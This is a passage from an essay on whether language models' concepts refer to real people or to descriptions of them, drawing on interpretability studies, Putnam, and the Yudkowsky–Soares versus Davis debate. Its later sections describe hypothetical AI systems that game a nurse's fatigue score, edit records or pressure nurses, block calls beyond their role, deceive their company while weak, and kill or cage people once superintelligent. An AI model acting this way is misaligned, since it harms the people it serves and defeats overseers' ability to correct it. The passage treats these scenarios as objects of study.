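Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in ordinary language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models the names of about 37,500 historical figures and trained linear probes to predict the year each person died. For the largest model, the probe reached an R² of about 0.84 on names it had not been trained on. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average year.

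So the model's activity when it reads a name carries a lot of information about when that person lived. But the researchers could check the probe only against recorded dates. If the records had the wrong year for a medieval abbot, the probe would score well by reproducing the mistake. The list also included only people whose dates somebody had recorded. We would expect the same result whether the model's state was about the abbot or about an encyclopaedia entry on him.

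In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. People and models agreed fairly well on features such as how emotional a word is. They agreed less on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something through smell or touch, and least on which parts of the body people use to interact with something. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

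This suggests that models get less complete information about bodies than about other things, which matters if "human" means embodied people. But it doesn't show that the word fails to refer to them. Someone who has never had a sense of smell can still refer to coffee, and Luke referred to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Closer agreement with people's ratings wouldn't show that the word does refer to them, because a model could predict how people rate "hand" from what they have written about hands.

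### Three nurses and three records

Relying on matching structure faces an older objection. Bertrand Russell had held that we know little more about the physical world than its structure. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that such knowledge would tell us almost nothing except how many things there are, because any collection of the right size can have any given structure if we are free to choose the relations. Putnam later made a similar argument about language, showing how to systematically change what words refer to while keeping every true sentence true.

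Imagine three nurses, Anna, Bea and Cleo, who are 160, 170 and 180 centimetres tall. The hospital has an accurate record for each of them, with her height written on it. A model trained on the hospital's text has a state for each name, and the three states lie in order along one direction. There are at least two ways to interpret them:

| In the model | Read as about people | Read as about descriptions |
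|---|---|---|
| "Anna", "Bea", "Cleo" | The three nurses | Their three records |
| "Is taller than" | Is taller than | Has a greater height written on it than |
| "Is human" | Is a human being | Describes a human being |

"Cleo is taller than Bea" is true of both the nurses and the records because 180 is more than 170. "Nobody here is taller than Cleo" and "Everyone taller than Bea is taller than Anna" are also true of both, and "Anna is taller than Bea" is false of both. If we reinterpret "has two legs" as "describes someone with two legs", and do the same for every other predicate, then every sentence that is true of the nurses is also true of the records, and every valid inference stays valid.

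This is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's suggestion that the right relations between concepts let us determine what those concepts refer to, and it arises even for the Othello board. If we swap every square with the one opposite it through the centre, so that C5 becomes F4, every legal game remains legal. Nothing in the pattern of moves makes a model's state about C5 rather than F4. We can say which square the state is about only because people use the token "C5" for that square.

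The same problem arises with photographs. Søgaard proposed grounding words by matching a language model's vectors with a vision model's. Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, objects that a geometric match between two sets of vectors is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Three photographs of the nurses against a height chart would have the same order as the nurses and their records.

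The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that some properties and relations are more natural than others and that reference favours the natural ones. This reply works well against a reading that pairs the nurses with three asteroids through some contrived relation. It works less well against a reading that uses the records, because the records are ordinary objects that writers read and copy from.

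Suppose a clerk accidentally swaps the heights on the records of two nurses, Anna and Bea. Ranking the nurses by height now gives a different order from ranking their records, and a model that learned from the records will match the records. So if we judge reference by matching structure, the model's concepts refer to the descriptions rather than the people when the two differ.

### What the structure is used for

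According to causal theories, the nurses' names refer to the nurses because people gave the names to them and not to their records. Putnam objected that "causes" is just another word whose reference we could reassign. The usual answer is that causation itself fixes reference, whatever the word "causes" refers to. That seems right, but it only settles what the names refer to. Both Anna and her record helped cause the model's internal state, so causation alone doesn't determine which of them the state is about.

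In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams considers how a model uses such a state. He thinks matching structure can give a state content if the system exploits the match, which involves two conditions.

One condition is that the relations between internal states affect what the system does. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which some relations between a model's states did affect its output. Adding a particular vector changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and, in other cases, from "China" to "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

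The other condition is that the match helps explain the system's success. Distances in a frog's brain activity could happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

What counts as success therefore matters. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people continue to write "Warsaw". A model that names Warsaw as the capital still succeeds if its task is to predict text, but makes a mistake if its task is to give correct answers. He thinks pre-training sets the first task and preference tuning can set the second.

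A model whose task is only to predict text might still use facts to do it. To continue a passage by someone who knows little geography, it could start from the real capitals and then adjust for the writer's likely mistakes. Similarly, Napoleon was about average height for his time, but many jokes portray him as tiny. A model might represent his actual height and adjust its prediction when the writer seems to believe the jokes, or it might only have learned which words appear near his name.

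Williams suggests an experiment that could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a model's states to match either the facts or the statistics of word use more closely, then see which change improved its performance more. They would score a model with only pre-training on how well it predicted text, and a tuned model on how often it was right. In a similar experiment with places, Chen and colleagues pushed two models' states away from a city's true location and found that the models got worse at naming its country. But Williams points out that they didn't test the match with word statistics. They also scored the models on giving true answers, although neither had been through preference tuning.

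The same experiment could in principle compare Napoleon with his reputation, but not Anna with an accurate record of her, because any change that matched one more closely would also match the other more closely. Williams accepts that the two structures have to differ somewhere for the test to work. His account therefore favours people over descriptions only if differences between them affected the model's success, and in pre-training, repeating a mistake that everyone repeats doesn't make the model less successful.

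### A whole profile of use

Rhee would look at the whole pattern of abilities involved in talking about Anna, including accepting corrections. He calls this pattern a "referential profile", and he rejects the idea that reference is a single link between a name and a person. People can share a topic without sharing mental images. In a physics lesson, one student may follow an explanation through a diagram, another through the algebra and a third by remembering an experiment, yet all three can agree about which quantities it concerns.

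As evidence that models have something similar, Rhee cites a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the pattern steered the model's answers towards the bridge. The model receives the bridge's name as several tokens, so Rhee takes this result to show that the model has combined them into a profile of one thing. But a pattern that was only about descriptions of the bridge might have had the same effect.

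Corrections are more helpful for distinguishing people from descriptions of them. If someone measures Anna and finds that her record is wrong, people change the record. A model that learns to predict text about such cases needs to keep Anna's height separate from the height written on her record. If "Anna" refers to the record, then "Anna's record" has to refer to something else, perhaps a photocopy. Putnam's method can always find something for it to refer to, but the result looks less and less like an interpretation in which the model is about descriptions, and more like the pairing with asteroids.

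This gives Rhee's account some reason to favour people. That reason still depends on history, as he accepts, because it comes from people who checked records against the world. A model could learn the same pattern of corrections from text exchanged by machines that had no contact with people, and the profile alone wouldn't connect that model to Anna.

Newman's exception about number also helps with the general word "human". Reinterpreting people as their records requires a different record for each person, but a training corpus individually describes only some of the more than eight billion people alive. The sentence "More than eight billion humans are alive" is therefore true of people but false of the descriptions in the corpus. A defender of the descriptive reading could add possible descriptions that nobody has written, but those aren't textual traces.

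A model might output that sentence only because it is common in the training text. Using the number in its reasoning would be better evidence. For example, the model might estimate the deaths in a flooded district from the depth of the water and the number of people living there, including those whom no record mentions.

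## An AI that knows what humans are and wants a substitute

A model that can estimate how many people a flood will kill, including people no record mentions, probably has an internal state that is about people. It might still do nothing to warn them. If the model's concept of a human refers to real people, it can be right or wrong about them, but that isn't enough to make it care about them.

### Four claims about one nurse

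Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draw up the nurses' rota and answer their messages. Someone who says that the system cares about people might be making any of these claims:

1. The word "human" in its messages refers to people.
2. One of its internal states refers to people.
3. That state helps set what the system pursues, and doesn't just help it pursue something else.
4. What the system pursues is still good for people in new circumstances.

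Each claim can be true while the next is false. The system might tell a tired nurse that nurses are human too only because its training text contains many similar messages. Its words would refer to people because of the words' history, as the name on a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare, even if nothing inside the system referred to people.

Now suppose the system does have a state that tracks how tired the nurse is. It has learned that tired nurses rarely argue, so it gives her the extra shifts that her colleagues would refuse. The state is about her and is accurate, but the system's goal is to fill the rota, and it uses her tiredness only for that.

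A better system might aim at rested nurses. While it controls only the rota, it gives a nurse enough nights off. Then the hospital connects it to the staff's phones, and it blocks a 3 a.m. call about her father's fall because the call would wake her. The system had been pursuing her rest all along, but this was good for her only while the system couldn't do much.

### Why human text might not help much

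Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think an AI could easily know what people are without caring about them. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that training on human text makes human concepts more available to an AI and makes it more likely to care about those concepts, but say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to waiting for monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typos would greatly improve the odds, but success would still be hopelessly unlikely.

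*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* argues that an AI could understand exactly what people mean by "filial responsibility" but care about its own, very different version. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly argued, in a passage that *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* quotes, that an AI may know its programmers meant something other than the goal they gave it, but will care about what they meant "only instrumentally".

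Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a model becomes like people by learning to predict them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar without getting drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would work against drunkenness, because a drunk actress would mix up her characters. They conclude that a model trained to produce kind words would be giving a performance.

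This is a good reason not to conclude that a model is kind because it writes kind text, but a weaker reason to think it isn't kind. Being drunk would make a model worse at predicting drunk people, but kindness wouldn't obviously have the same effect on predicting kind people. Besides training models to predict text, developers reward some answers over others, which might turn a concept the model used for prediction into part of what it pursues.

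### A chatbot called Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares expect rewards to work less neatly, with training giving an AI a mixture of drives similar to the one natural selection gave people. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it gave them many separate drives, such as hunger and a wish for status, that tended to lead to children. Those drives persisted when the link to children weakened.

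Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes how the book applies this to Mink, an invented chatbot that a company trains to keep users chatting. The outcome depends on how closely Mink's preferences match what it was rewarded for:

| What Mink ends up wanting | What it does once it is superintelligent |
|---|---|
| People who chat and express delight | Puts people in cages and makes them chat |
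| The best possible chat partners | Kills everyone and talks to AIs it has made for the purpose |
| Whatever most strongly activates its detector for engagement | Has those AIs send it odd strings of letters |

In the version with the cages, Mink's goal is about real people, and this is terrible for them. In the version with artificial partners, Mink can tell these AIs from humans. While it is still weak, it keeps the company happy by saying it wants good chats with humans, so it must know a fair amount about the humans who run the company. Its concept of humans may be perfectly accurate, but its goal depends on a different concept, "good chat partner", which humans happened to fit during training. The version with odd strings resembles the problem with the toad, whose brain cells might be about the image on its retina and not the worm.

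Another *Book Review* applies the argument to the hope that an AI might keep people as pets. If people satisfy some wish the AI has, it can probably design something that satisfies the wish better. This seems right if the wish is for something with certain qualities, but a widow who misses her husband wants him in particular, and a more entertaining man wouldn't satisfy her wish. An AI's concern for people would rule out substitutes only if it were like the widow's, and Mink's interest in conversation isn't. Mink is invented (Yudkowsky and Soares call its simplest version a toy example), so it illustrates how an AI's concern could be for something other than people themselves, but not how likely this is.

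### Caring about people in the wrong way

An AI might care about people themselves and still harm them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also want to preserve humans but alter them first, much as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

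In another of their examples, the AI counts almost all living things as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. This is a failure of reference, because the AI's concept of a person applies to the wrong creatures. A better account of what the AI's state was about could reveal that problem in advance. It couldn't reveal the problem with the wishes, because the AI's concept in that example refers to the right creatures.

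Reference still matters to the remedy that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible in principle, which is to give an AI a goal that "points at" humanity and at what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They think this wouldn't require anyone to list every human value. Such a goal has to be about people, including people whose wishes no one has written down. They doubt that current training methods could produce it.

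### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) is a dialogue between Doomimir, who thinks advanced AI will end in disaster, and Simplicia, who doesn't see why it must. "The genie knows, but doesn't care," Doomimir tells her. He describes an alien whose captors force her to act in a play. Her character's obedience is no comfort to a director who wonders whether she is planning to rebel.

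Simplicia replies that the alien had goals before anyone gave her a script, and learned her lines to avoid punishment. A neural network has no goals before it is trained. In a comment on the dialogue, one reader argues that there is no evidence of an agent behind the characters GPT-4 plays, and that models haven't come to look more like agents as they have become more intelligent.

Her own case starts from the fact that language models do useful work by generalizing from how people do things. A system called SayCan used a language model to turn "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge and bringing it to the user. When a model stops imitating people well and gets stuck repeating a phrase, it becomes useless rather than skilfully pursuing some other goal.

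Simplicia doesn't discuss substitutes for people, but her argument extends to them. When people write about care, the person cared for usually matters more than any sign that she is well. A nurse who keeps perfect charts while her patients get bedsores is a bad nurse in almost any story. A model that learned about care from such text would learn that looking after the chart instead of the patient doesn't count as care. If tuning then rewarded it for acting on that concept, it could well care about actual patients from the start.

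Simplicia also answers the point about the monkeys. Researchers trained a small network on 80% of the problems in addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems, so the network never saw about 700 of them. The number of possible ways to answer those 700 has more than 1,200 digits, and only one way gets them all right. The network still learned a method that got them right. So training can usually end up at a target that is a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

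This is a strong reply to any argument that only counts possible goals. But the researchers knew the right answers to the problems the network hadn't seen, so they could check that it had learned addition rather than something else that fitted the training problems equally well. With people, caring about the nurse and caring about her approval can earn the same reward in almost every training example. Simplicia's argument needs networks to learn to care about the nurse more naturally than about her approval. The bedsores story is some reason to think they do, but it's far from conclusive.

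Simplicia claims only that the problem isn't obviously hopeless. *Alignment will happen by default* goes further and argues that AIs are already coming to do what people intend. It describes current ones as "really nice and somewhat naive". *What Values May an AI Learn?* also says that starting from human reasoning probably helps explain why current models are mostly nice, but warns that more reinforcement learning may weaken the effect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons, as Mink would while it was weak, and that most of those reasons wouldn't survive a large increase in the model's power.

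A more informative test would offer the model a substitute. The rota system could be given the option to improve a nurse's fatigue score either by letting her sleep or by changing the score. If it reliably let her sleep, even when nobody would notice the difference, that would be better evidence of concern for her than any number of sympathetic messages. It still wouldn't show what the system would do with her phone. Simplicia herself imagines a servant who enjoys taking her orders and might use magical mind control to make her bossier.

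### Finding Anna

The dialogue opens with GPT-4 agreeing that a user may shut it down to adjust its goals. John Wentworth, who answered Davis in a comment and then in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023), objects that the user only typed a sentence about shutting it down, and that someone who really wanted to do it would stop the program. He calls treating the two as the same a confusion of symbols with their referents.

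Wentworth accepts that a system's words can connect to the world if it writes plans and carries them out through software with physical effects. He would still judge such a system by what it did when it noticed someone about to switch it off, not by its answers to questions. Another commenter suggests giving ChatGPT a function that supposedly deletes the model, telling it to shut itself down, and seeing whether it calls the function. A third expects words in these systems to keep their conventional meanings by default, since most of the systems' usefulness depends on that.

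Wentworth doesn't apply this to reference to people, but it suggests an argument against the view that a model's states are only about words. Suppose an AI agent has to get a message to Anna, a nurse whose record still lists her old ward. The agent calls there, learns that she has left, finds two Annas on the staff list, works out which is the right one and reaches her. A system that tracked only the record would have stopped at the old ward. So an agent that can reliably find, help or deceive particular people must track them in some way, and a sceptic has to explain what this tracking lacks.

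One answer is that other people keep track of Anna for the agent. A postman who knows where she lives can deliver an envelope to her even if nothing in it is about her. This explains how an agent can reach her by sending a message to an address someone supplied, but it works less well for an agent that discovers the address is wrong and keeps looking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer instead that the agent doesn't intend to refer to Anna, so it doesn't mean her when it uses her name, and they may be right about that, but the agent can still find her.

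The argument supports only the claim that an agent's concepts refer to what it must track to succeed. An agent that tricks Anna into typing her password needs to track whoever uses her account, which could be a chatbot answering her e-mail. An agent that has to get insulin to her before she collapses needs to track a living body. Neither case shows that the agent has a concept covering all humans. Neither shows concern for Anna either, since a debt collector may track her more closely than her friends do without caring about her.

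### If the concern were only about words

If a model's states were only about words, its concern for people might seem empty. *Semiotic Grounding as a Precondition* comes close to this conclusion. It argues that alignment is impossible to the extent that an AI is a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without connecting them to the world, and has an incoherent model of the world that it can't correct. This argument seems to depend largely on the inability to correct mistakes. A model that could never learn that Anna had changed wards would be a poor guardian for her, whether its states were about her or only about words.

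Such concern would be empty in the sense that harm to Anna wouldn't make it a failure, but it could still do her good. An incubator keeps a baby alive even though nothing in it is about babies. In Davis's sequel, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia says that for safety it doesn't matter whether an actress is "really drunk" as long as she stays in character. Similarly, a system that only ever produced the words of a good colleague might serve the nurses well for years.

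But a goal that is only about words can also do harm. Suppose the rota system aims for records that describe every nurse as rested. On most days, the easiest way to get such records is to let the nurses rest. If the system gains the power to edit the records, editing them is easier. If the nurses write the records themselves, it could pressure them into writing that they slept well. It could do this without a concept of a tired human being, as long as it had some way to get the nurses to write those words.
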